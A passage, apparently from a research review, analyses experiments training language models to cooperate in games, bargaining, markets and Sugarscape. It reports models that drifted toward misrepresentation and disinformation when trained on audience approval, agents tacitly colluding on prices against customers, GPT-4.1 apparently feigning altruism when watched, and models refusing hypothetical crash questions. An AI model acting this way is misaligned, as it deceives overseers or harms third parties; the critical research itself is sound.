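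Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

β sets the strength of the new term, and the bracket adds up the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, with older rounds counting less. If the sum is positive, meaning the earlier rounds went well for the player, the term rewards moves that benefit the other player. If it is negative, the term rewards moves that hurt the other player.

In a two-round example with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, and with β and γ both set to 1, the players still choose by tossing a coin. Each expects 2 points per round, so a player's advantage in a round is its points minus 2. The player's first-round advantage is positive if the other player cooperated (3 or 4 points) and negative if it defected (0 or 1). Likewise, the other player's second-round advantage is positive if the player cooperates and negative if it defects. The table averages over the other player's second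 coin toss.

| First round | Own first-round advantage | Second move | Own advantage | Other's advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 + 1.5 × 1 = +1 |
| Both cooperated | +1 | Defect | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 − 1.5 × 1 = −1 |
| Only the other defected | −2 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 − 1.5 × 2 = −3.5 |
| Only the other defected | −2 | Defect | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = +3.5 |

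Selfish training would use only the fourth column and favour defection in both cases. With the new term, the total is positive when the player copies the other's first move, so the training pushes towards tit-for-tat.

The bracket is empty in the first round, so the formula doesn't directly reward opening with cooperation. But once the other player has learned to return cooperation, opening with it earns more points over the whole game, so the player's own advantage is enough to encourage it.

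The method needs careful tuning. If β is too small, the models become greedy as before. If it is too large, they can increase the new term by making moves that are bad for themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Trust-and-Split. The training program also needs both players' points, which are easy to get when a model plays against itself but harder to get when the other player belongs to another company.

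### What the trained models achieved

In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with Advantage Alignment learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. They behaved similarly in Trust-and-Split. In one game, the partner asked for all the coins despite having the losing hand, and the trained model did the same in the next round. The model returned to cooperating when the partner did.

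The researchers also wrote prompts that tell a model to play tit-for-tat, with an explanation of what cooperating and defecting mean in each game. A model that follows such a prompt exactly should earn the same as one that has learned the strategy. These are the average points per round that each strategy earns over ten rounds of Trust-and-Split, calculated from the rules:

| Player | With a copy of itself | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector |
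|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Constant defector | 27.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, prompted or trained | 50 | 50 | 27.3 |

The prompt takes much less compute than training, but its writer must know in advance what counts as defecting. Models trained with Advantage Alignment learned this from the points.

In both Trust-and-Split and a similar game without messages, two of the eight training runs ended in constant defection, and the models in those runs also began to break the required answer format. In the game without messages, where the players divide hats, books and balls whose values both can see, the trained models earned about 86% of the reward possible with full cooperation. That game's two failed runs probably account for more than half of the shortfall. A single defection in this game could also make the successful models defect permanently, which is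 risky with partners who make occasional mistakes.

As a more demanding test, Piche and colleagues checked whether a new model could learn to exploit the trained ones. They stopped training the six successful models from Trust-and-Split and trained a selfish model against each. These selfish models learned to cooperate, whereas the one facing GPT-5 Nano had learned to cheat. This fits the earlier calculation, because a selfish player does better by cooperating when its partner retaliates reliably enough. The result is good evidence that the strategy resists exploitation, although an operator would first have to recognise and discard the failed runs.

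### Training against varied partners

Both remedies change the reward or how the algorithm uses it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, kept the selfish reward and varied the partners. Their agents were small recurrent networks that read the history of moves, not language models. They played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned 1 point each, mutual defection earned 0, and a lone defector earned 2 while the cooperator lost 1.

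In half of the games, the agent played another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed strategy chosen at random, with one probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent it had.

With this mixture, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or told the agents at the start who their opponent was. Variety therefore seems to help because agents have to work out how their opponent behaves and adapt during the game.

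An agent that adapts well could simply become better at exploiting others, so to find out why this leads to cooperation, Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply within a game. The researchers then stopped training one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, using its partner's ability to adapt to make it cooperate while keeping an unfair share of the points. Finally, they had two extortionate agents play each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training strengthened this effect until both cooperated.

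The last step was less reliable with one of the two algorithms, a standard method called A2C. Its agents moved towards cooperation at first but sometimes went back to defecting. Agents trained on the full mixture also mostly defected once they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't resemble tit-for-tat. But models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with a partner who always cooperates, so they would be safer for a user whose own agent is naively generous.

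Weis and colleagues argue that their method should suit large language models, because these models already adapt to what they read and have learned from very varied text. This is plausible but untested. Piche and colleagues had their models play half of their games against stored earlier versions of themselves, and this didn't lead to cooperation without the Advantage Alignment term. But earlier versions of one model vary much less than random strategies do. The obvious next experiment is to train a language model selfishly on the mixture that worked for the small networks.

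### Self-play in a bargaining game

An earlier experiment varied only how each player's reward depended on the other's score. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items. The players exchange messages, then privately submit what they want to take. If the two proposals don't exactly divide the items, both players get nothing.

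Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the number of points its items are worth to it and Y is the number of points its partner's items are worth to the partner. With λ = 1, both players do best by maximizing their combined points. With λ = 0, each player's reward depends only on its own items, but both still need a deal. With λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

For each objective, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process up to ten times. They also had 60 people play against the cooperative and mixed versions. The table shows the average reward before training and the best result afterwards.

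| Objective | Against itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The rows use different scales because the cooperative reward counts both players' points. Two models with the mixed objective earned 5.8 points each. Their total of 11.6 was close to the cooperative pair's 12.1. Selfish training did little harm here because a player who demands too much in Deal or No Deal gets nothing. In Trust-and-Split, where it did more harm, a greedy player gets coins without the other's consent.

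Most of the improvement came from GPT-3.5 learning to follow the rules and reach a deal, and it learned little about bargaining. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or contradicted its earlier messages. After training, it did so in 96.4% of games with the mixed objective and 91% with the cooperative one. In mixed games with people that ended in a deal, its score didn't rise during training. Even after cooperative training, only 38% of games with people ended in a division where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

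With λ = −1, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4. In early trials, it also routinely failed to reach agreements with people. This is a weak test of what competition does to a model, because in the zero-sum version a player who would lose from a deal can refuse it and get zero. GPT-3.5 is also long outdated, and newer models would hardly need ten rounds of training to learn the rules.

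### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In the games described so far, selfish training mainly hurt the other player. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied harm to an audience. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material.

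The model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini, given short character descriptions, played twenty people who each chose the version they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, the models wrote texts about 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked these texts for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of texts it flagged before training, after training on the winning texts, and after training on the comments as well.

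| Task and content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 → 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 → 24.5 / 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 → 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 / 5.5 |

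Across two models and five kinds of content, the share of flagged texts rose in nine of ten cases. The exception is disinformation in Llama's social media posts. In one flagged text, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which make the changes sound larger than they are. The biggest, 188.6%, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 posts per hundred. That would matter on a platform with millions of posts. But the 14% rise in misrepresentation by Llama amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of texts three times, and in two of the three checks it flagged the same share before and after training. Repeating the checks doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

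The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again, with average relative increases of 19% and 18%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So the evidence is strongest for populist language and misrepresentation, and the nine-out-of-ten figure applies only to the original audience.

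The definition of disinformation is also crude. GPT-4o flagged any figure that wasn't in the source text, so it counted correct figures from the model's general knowledge as disinformation and missed invented claims that contained no numbers.

The training made the texts slightly more persuasive. The simulated audience preferred the versions that also learned from comments to the untrained models in 50.5% to 57.5% of choices. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. But they saw only 49 pairs of descriptions, and at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's descriptions would have been misleading. So the model probably won mostly by writing more appealing text. Qwen's sales results are consistent with this, since its misrepresentation rose while its success with customers hardly changed.

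El and Zou conclude that market competition erodes alignment by making models less truthful and less safe. Their experiment shows that training on an audience's approval can have this effect even when the prompt asks for accuracy. It doesn't show that competition is the cause, because they compared the trained models only with untrained ones. The two competing texts also came from the same model, so no rival was learning at the same time. A company without competitors could have produced the same training data by asking an audience which of two drafts it liked better.

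An objective that rewards only a player's own success doesn't always make a model less honest, either. In Deal or No Deal, the share of messages with false or contradictory statements fell from 27% to 6% under the mixed objective, probably because confused messages often left both players without a deal. In El and Zou's experiment, the simulated customers couldn't check the pitches against the original product information, so an invented detail could win a sale without penalty. Testing whether competition matters would require training the same models on the same tasks with other objectives, such as how satisfied buyers are once they know the facts. Training a version on randomly chosen drafts would also show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

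## Whether trained cooperation reaches new settings

Developers who train a model on the prisoner's dilemma hope it will also cooperate in negotiations, shared projects and markets. Researchers call it transfer when a trained behaviour appears in a setting that was not part of the training. A model that cooperates in training may have learned which label to write, a strategy such as tit-for-tat, or a general regard for other players. All of these can earn the same reward in the training game, so researchers have to change the setting to find out which one the model learned. The changes they have tried range from a new story around the same payoffs to tasks that contain no game.

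### New stories and new teammates

Hsing and colleagues trained their seed agent, the model that argues for cooperation in team discussions, on five stories. They then tested it on three other versions of the game: one about a trade war, one about dividing scarce computer chips, and one with no story, only colours and points. Teams with seed agents cooperated about as often in these versions as in the training stories.

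The change was modest, though. All eight versions have essentially the same payoff structure, and the wording of the two new stories reveals which option is cooperative. A team chooses between keeping trade open and imposing tariffs, or between requesting a standard share of chips and requesting priority. A seed could pick the cooperative option from these words without using the points. One test would be to swap the payoffs but keep the wording. If tariffs then made both teams better off, a seed that based its choice on the points would argue for tariffs.

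Hsing and colleagues also placed their Qwen seeds among models from Meta and Mistral, to test whether the seeds could get unfamiliar teammates to cooperate. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which a team of five cooperated.

| Teammates | Version | No seed | One seed | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No story | 62 | 90 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trade war | 64 | 94 | 96 |
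| Llama 3.1 8B | Computer chips | 70 | 92 | 98 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | No story | 36 | 79 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Trade war | 46 | 66 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Computer chips | 42 | 52 | 85 |

One seed helped in every case, but for the Mistral models its effect was 43 percentage points in the version without a story and only 10 in the version about chips.

The last column is odd because three seeds are a majority and should be able to make the team cooperate in every round. In the chips story with Mistral teammates, the team cooperated in only 85% of rounds with three seeds and 84% with four. Some seeds must have voted to defect, although their training examples all ended with a vote for cooperation. Because a majority can decide the vote without its teammates, these figures measure how consistently the seeds cooperate in an unfamiliar story with unfamiliar teammates.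 They don't support Hsing and colleagues' conclusion that enough seeds can overcome the differences between model families. The seeds are fairly consistent, but less so than in the version without a story.

The training recipe also worked on a second model. A seed made from Llama 3.1 8B raised cooperation among unmodified Llama models from 62.7% to 97.0%.

### New payoffs and new dilemmas

Tennant and colleagues changed the payoffs too. After training small Gemma models on the prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards, they had the models play four other games with two moves each. They also relabelled the moves, so that a model that had only learned to write "action1" wouldn't appear to be making moral choices.

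They claim only that certain strategies carried over, namely the utilitarian model's nearly constant cooperation and the deontological model's habit of answering in kind.

Similar choices across games are good evidence that a model has generalized the deontological rule, but ambiguous evidence that it has generalized the utilitarian one. In one version of snowdrift, for example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives nothing, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 1. The total is 4 if both cooperate but 6 if exactly one does. The deontological rule still forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated, but a utilitarian whose partner always cooperates should defect, because that raises the total. If a model trained on the utilitarian reward keeps cooperating here, it has carried over a strategy but lost the concern for the total that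 the reward was meant to teach.

An and Du object more broadly that the many training steps and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that Tennant and colleagues' models generalise. They seem right about the similarity. Every test game still had two players, two labels and four outcomes, and the swapped-label test had shown how much the models relied on such surface features. The number of steps matters less, because long training makes memorising more likely but doesn't make the test games any more like the training games.

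An and Du tested their models on written dilemmas, which vary much more in wording than payoff tables do. After training on 119 dilemmas, the utilitarian and deontological versions gave answers to 50 others that were much closer to the theory each was trained on. But all the dilemmas come from one collection, each has two options, and Claude supplied the correct answers to both sets in the same way. An and Du call a dilemma out-of-distribution if it wasn't in the training set, a standard that the trade-war version of the Red-Black Game also meets.

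An and Du's dilemmas may allow a shortcut like the one in Tennant and colleagues' games. The first option is the deontological answer in 74.7% of the full set of 680 dilemmas and the utilitarian answer in 58.5%, a difference of 110 dilemmas. An and Du trained and tested only on dilemmas from the 171 where the theories disagree, which must account for the whole difference. Within the 171, a model could therefore agree with deontology at least 64% of the time by always choosing the first option, or with utilitarianism at least 64% of the time by always choosing the second. A model could also get similar results from a general habit of refusing or of acting, since in the dilemma about the wounded soldier, for example, the first option is to refuse to kill him. These shortcuts probably don't explain the whole change, but shuffling the options would have removed the one based on their order, with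 no drawback.

### Trading to survive

Hsing and colleagues also put the trained Qwen model into a version of Sugarscape, a simulation published by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in 1996, where the rules are quite different. In their version, 100 agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares where sugar and spice grow. Every agent uses up some of both in each of 100 time steps and dies when either runs out. Half the agents need a lot of sugar and little spice, and the other half need the reverse. An agent that uses 4 units of sugar per step and starts with 45 will starve in the twelfth step unless it finds or buys more. Agents that avoid starvation die of old age after 60 to 100 steps.

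When two agents meet, they chat, negotiate a trade and then each decide whether to hand over what they promised. This decision is a small prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that keeps its own goods while the other delivers gets the other's goods for free. Afterwards, the agents update their beliefs, rules of behaviour and trust in each other.

Hsing and colleagues compared 100 copies of the trained model with 100 copies of the unmodified one. All 200 had the same exploiter prompt, with the lowest possible ratings for trust and fairness and the highest for self-interest.

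| | Unmodified | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan in steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Sugar and spice left at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The difference is very large, and since the prompts were identical, it must come from the weights. The training used only team debates about Red and Black, so some effect of it clearly carried over to a new kind of interaction.

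It is less clear what carried over from training. Trading kept the agents alive, so a rational exploiter would also have traded, at least with partners it expected to meet again. The trained agents may have become kinder or better at recognising a useful deal. Trades can also fail because of formatting errors, since agents have to write their proposals in a fixed computer format. It would be useful to add the general-reasoning control as a third population here, since it helped rule out some of these explanations in the Red-Black Game.

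Hsing and colleagues see a sign of changed character in the agents' "identity leaning", a number from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. Both populations started at −0.8. The trained agents' scores rose by 0.046 on average and the others' by 0.002. A single encounter can move the score by up to 0.1, so the trained agents' average rise over a lifetime of mostly successful trades was less than half of what one encounter can add. They still rated themselves as very selfish when they died, though their behaviour had changed far more than their self-ratings.

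Agents traded only within their own population, so the figures don't show what happens when a trained agent meets a cheat. The training examples taught the model to keep cooperating after being exploited, so a trained agent in Sugarscape could repeatedly give its sugar to the same cheat.

A user might also object to an agent that completes trades despite an exploiter prompt, because it is disregarding at least the spirit of its instructions. Here the user would have gained from the trades, but a user who wants a hard bargainer might not get one.

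### Choosing a car

Lu and colleagues also tested their self-interested and universalising versions of GPT-4o on a problem less like the training games. They asked both models questions from experiments by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan about self-driving cars that must either stay on course and kill pedestrians or swerve and kill their own passengers. People in those experiments approved of cars that save the most lives but preferred to buy ones that protect the passengers. This is a social dilemma, because everyone is safer on the road if others buy the cars that save the most lives.

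In the first scenario, the car carries one passenger and could hit ten pedestrians. The untrained model and both trained ones said in every run that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice. This can't show whether the training transferred, since there was no difference left to find. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's own safety training may have produced this answer. (The models had often refused to discuss such crashes at all until a prompt assured them that the study was hypothetical.)

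In the second scenario, the model rated from 0 to 100 how willing it would be to buy each type of car if it were riding with a family member or with a co-worker. The human figures for the life-saving car were read off a chart.

| Car and fellow passenger | Untrained | Self-interested | Universalising | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving, family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Life-saving, co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
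| Protective, family member | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protective, co-worker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the self-interested model adapts to its personal stakes and that the universalising model treats everyone alike. The third row contradicts the first claim. A selfish buyer travelling with family should want the car that protects its passengers, but this model's willingness to buy that car was zero in every run. It mostly refused both cars. Its answers for the life-saving car averaged 20, and their spread is what we would expect if about 40 of the 200 runs answered 100 and the rest answered 0, so the model had no moderate preference in any single run.

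The universalising model treated family and co-workers almost alike, with a gap of about 1 point for the life-saving car. But the untrained model's gap was under 6 points, and the two models were about equally willing to buy that car. The moral training therefore changed little here except to reduce interest in the protective car, which the selfish training also did. The training changed the answers, but not in the way one would expect from either formula.

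### When sellers cooperate

In the pricing experiment, cooperation between the players harms someone else. Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 each to make, and they set prices at the same time, round after round. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

100 · e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units, and likewise for firm 2. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Two reference points follow from this formula. At a price of 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone (the Nash price). At 1.93, the firms' joint profit is highest, and a monopolist who owned both would choose this price.

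If each firm could choose only between these two prices, the profits would be as follows, with the row firm's first:

| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging the high price is the cooperative move. When firms reach such prices without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Moving from the low price to the high one raises the firms' combined profit by about 23. Customers pay 31% more and buy 73 units instead of 94. By the standard measure for this type of demand, their benefit from buying falls by about 39, so they lose more than the firms gain. A model that has learned to cooperate with any other player could seriously harm customers in a market like this.

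Lu and colleagues had each model play a copy of itself in three runs of 300 rounds. The agents saw up to 100 past rounds of prices and profits and kept notes on their plans. The "collusive" prompt stressed long-run profit, while the "competitive" prompt encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting the rival increases sales. These are the average prices in the last 20 rounds:

| Model | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
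|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Universalising | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Untrained GPT-4o, which had cooperated in almost every game, was the worst of the three models for customers. With the collusive prompt, it set prices about four-fifths of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The universalising model was the best for customers, and with the competitive prompt it charged slightly less than the Nash price. Lu and colleagues regard this low price as consistent with universalising and suggest that such training could reduce the risk of collusion.

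But their formula predicts the opposite. It puts half the weight on what a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, and those earnings are highest at the monopoly price. In a single round, two agents who followed the formula exactly would settle on a price of about 1.71, well above the 1.47 that two selfish agents would charge. Asking "What if everybody did that?" protects customers only if the effects on them are counted, and the formula counts only the agent's own profit. If the training had transferred as designed, one would expect it to encourage collusion.

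The low prices probably have some other cause. Lu and colleagues note that the universalising model tended to settle on a price and hardly change it. With only three runs per prompt, its average could depend a good deal on where each run settled. When they paired it with the self-interested model under the collusive prompt, it charged 1.68 on average and its rival 1.66. At those prices the self-interested model earns about 30.5 per round and the universalising model about 28.5, so keeping its price nearly fixed slightly reduced its earnings.

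The prompt mattered at least as much as the training. Switching from the competitive to the collusive prompt raised prices by 0.20 to 0.31, depending on the model. The largest price difference between two models with the same prompt was 0.20. A company that wants to avoid collusion should therefore first check its instructions about profit.

Lu and colleagues also ran four standard safety tests. They report that fine-tuning made the model much harder to trick into harmful answers, reduced biased answers about social groups and made it less likely to refuse harmless requests, while its accuracy on short factual questions stayed about the same. These improvements are surprising after training on 400 examples about payoffs, but they can't simply be credited to moral preferences. Every example also contained careful step-by-step reasoning, which might be what helped. If the self-interested version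 improved as much as the universalising one, the formula contributed little to the improvements.

### From number games to harmful actions

In the settings furthest from training, models have so far changed their behaviour without showing much sign of the intended principle. The abstract of *Pedagogical Games*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used moral rewards to fine-tune a language model on purely numerical games with no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to those games.

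"Up to" marks the best case. The effect required training on repeated public goods games and an environment whose complexity matched the model's ability. Pairwise games about reciprocity didn't produce it.

The second condition fits Singh's experiment, in which the game was too easy to teach the larger model much. A game that is far too hard would presumably also fail, because a small model can't learn which of its moves led to the reward.

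The first condition is more interesting. In a pairwise game, a model can do well by reacting to its partner's last move. In a public goods game, each contribution is spread over the whole group, so a player can't use it to reward or punish anyone in particular. Many harmful actions outside games, such as stealing from a stranger, hurt someone who has done nothing to the agent and will never be able to retaliate. A habit of reciprocity doesn't help in such cases, but a habit of considering effects on the group might. This explanation is speculative. If the finding holds up, though, much of the training in this field may transfer poorly, because Tennant and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Singh, and Piche and colleagues all used two-player games.

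Lessons from games can also make agents do worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a curriculum of increasingly complex games that led up to a repeated public goods game with punishment. The curriculum lowered the agents' payoffs in that game by 27.4%. Lower payoffs don't necessarily mean less cooperation, since punishment also uses up points, but the agents clearly hadn't learned what the curriculum was meant to teach. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the results of this kind of teaching depend heavily on its design. A much simpler measure worked better in their four-player stag hunt, where letting the agents send a single word raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3%.

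### What a convincing test needs

A good test starts with a prediction that could fail. Chen and colleagues point out that games make this easy, because an evaluator can vary the prompt, the role and the payoffs and so separate stable behaviour from noise caused by wording. Take a public goods game with four players in which a program multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally. A player who contributes one token loses 1 − m/4 if nobody else changes anything, and gains m − 1 if everyone does the same. With equal weight on the two, as in Lu and colleagues' formula, contributing is worthwhile when

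½ · (m/4 − 1) + ½ · (m − 1) > 0,

that is, when m is greater than 1.6. A player who cares about the group's total should contribute whenever m is above 1, and a purely selfish one only when m is above 4. A model that has just learned that contributing is good will do it at any value, even when the pot shrinks. Four kinds of learning thus predict four different patterns, and an evaluator can tell them apart by changing one number. In the pricing game, a similar calculation showed that lower prices weren't the success they had seemed to be.

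Outside games there are seldom formulas to compare with, so the choice of comparison models matters more. Comparing only with the untrained model is not enough, because any further training changes a model somewhat. A better comparison is a model trained on the same games for the same number of steps with random or selfish rewards. Researchers should also repeat the whole training several times, not just the test. They should choose the final version of the model before they look at the test results, which An and Du didn't do.

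The test partners should include some who exploit cooperation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), the paper that introduced the MoralSim scenarios, cites evidence that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. If a test reports only the cooperation rate, a model that keeps cooperating while being exploited would score well. So would a model whose cooperation harms people who aren't players, such as the customers in the pricing game.

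Finally, to test whether training improved a model's values, the moral action has to lower the model's payoff. In Sugarscape, trading honestly was also the way to stay alive, so the result could reflect better judgment rather than better values. In the MoralSim scenarios, honouring a contract means giving up points. If a trained model honoured it more often than a control model, a better understanding of its own interest couldn't explain the difference.

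## What remains when the influence is removed

Researchers can test what a model has learned by changing the setting, or by keeping the setting similar and removing whatever made the model cooperate, such as a prompt, generous partners or an audience. If cooperation then stops, the model was probably just responding to its circumstances. If it continues, the model may have changed, or it may still be responding to something the influence left in its input.

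### What a model can carry forward

Playing a game doesn't change a language model's weights unless someone trains the model on the results. The model picks each word using the probabilities p(word | text, weights), where the text is whatever is in its context window, the limited amount it can read at once. Suppose one copy of a model has played a hundred rounds with altruists and another has played a hundred with cheats. If both copies then receive the same text, their probabilities are identical because they still have the same weights. An unmodified model can therefore retain a lesson only as text, such as a list of past moves, a summary it wrote, or a file that a program puts back into the prompt.

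Showing models records of earlier rounds can have a large effect on their contributions. In *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), models made a decision in a public goods game with these records either shown or hidden. When the prompt said another round was very likely, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 percentage points for models with supervised fine-tuning only, and by 22 for versions with further training on preferences or rewards. When the prompt said this was the last round, the records still lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points respectively, although punishing anyone was now pointless. The last-round effects varied widely between models.

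Written notes can also affect how a model treats new partners. In Sugarscape, the trading simulation, agents store their beliefs and rules as text and revise them after every encounter. Hsing and colleagues mixed trained altruists with agents whose starting beliefs were neutral. Between steps 61 and 80, the completion rate for trades between neutral agents was 55% when half the population was altruistic, 10% when a fifth was, and 18% when there were no altruists. Many neutral agents starved before then, so the survivors may have been better traders from the start.

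### Ten rounds with altruists

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether playing alongside altruists has a lasting effect. Ten players started with 10 tokens each and decided every round what share of their current wealth to contribute to a shared pot. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to its contributor that round. In some groups, one or two players were scripted to contribute everything every round.

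GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3 controlled the other players. Half the groups saw what each player had contributed, and the other half saw only the average. Half knew the game would last ten rounds, while the others were told to expect it to continue indefinitely. Three runs of every combination gave 108 groups and 972 model-controlled players.

Without altruists, contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth and then fell by about 3 percentage points per round in the researchers' baseline estimate. Adding one altruist almost stopped this decline, and adding two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as adding one altruist.

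Each model then played a single round with "9 new strangers", without altruists or a record of earlier contributions. It kept only the last summary of its beliefs. The number of altruists it had played with earlier no longer had a significant overall effect. The differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek contributed about 4.1 of 10 tokens on average, Gemini remained very generous, and GPT-4.1 usually gave very little.

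Hu and colleagues conclude that the altruists made the models comply but didn't lead them to internalise a norm. But the models' weights were fixed, so a norm could only have survived in the summary, and the experiment tested whether a short summary was enough to preserve one. Adding one condition with the full record and another with no summary would show how much the record and the summary each matter.

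The single round also gave selfish players less reason to contribute. In the ten-round game, wealth carries over, so a contribution gives the other players more to contribute later. Suppose the other nine always contribute 55% of their wealth. Contributing a token costs a player 0.7 tokens immediately but makes the others 2.7 tokens richer in total. Their larger contributions then return about 0.45 tokens to the player in the next round and 0.86 in the one after, which more than covers the loss. A selfish player could sensibly contribute early in the ten-round game and give nothing in the single round. This incentive existed with or without altruists, so it doesn't explain why their effect disappeared. But because of it, a drop in contributions doesn't show that the earlier cooperation was insincere.

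The researchers also claim that the altruists made the models more pessimistic and more inclined to free-ride, but their figures don't show that the models became more selfish. With two altruists in the group, the models underestimated the others' average contribution by 5.0 points more than without altruists, and their own contributions fell by 4.1 points relative to their estimates. That average includes the altruists, who contribute everything. If the models contribute 59%, for example, a player's nine partners average (2 × 100 + 7 × 59)/9, or about 68%. The models are then 9 points below their partners, and the two gaps have to add up to that difference. The combined gap therefore only shows that the models gave less than the altruists.

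### GPT-4.1 as a chameleon

When contributions were public and the group had two altruists, GPT-4.1's contributions rose relative to what it expected the others to give. Hu and colleagues call this the "Chameleon Effect" and suggest that the model was feigning altruism because the others could see its contributions. In their discussion, they say it returned to self-interest as soon as the scrutiny ended.

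The GPT-4.1 results contradict the idea that players only adapt to those around them, since such players should have changed their behaviour when the group changed. GPT-4.1 players from groups with altruists and visibility gave about 2 tokens more in the single round with strangers than the separate effects of model, altruists and visibility would predict. This was the only combination that had a lasting effect for GPT-4.1. These players' summaries may have described an unusually strong norm, which one could check by reading them. The result could also be chance, because only six groups had this combination and the statistical model tested many combinations at once.

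### Taking the seed agents out

Hsing and colleagues replaced the seed agents with unmodified models partway through the Red-Black Game, once teams were cooperating steadily.

| Seeds in the team of five | Cooperation before removal (%) | Cooperation after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 82.5 |

All three rates after removal are far above the 24.8% for unmodified teams that never had a seed, but that comparison overstates the seed's lasting effect. Teams with one seed normally cooperated in only 62% of rounds, so the 92.6% shows that the teams in the removal test were already unusually cooperative. Some of them might have cooperated more than average even without a seed. The 24.8% also comes from three test versions of the game, while the removal test included stories from the training set.

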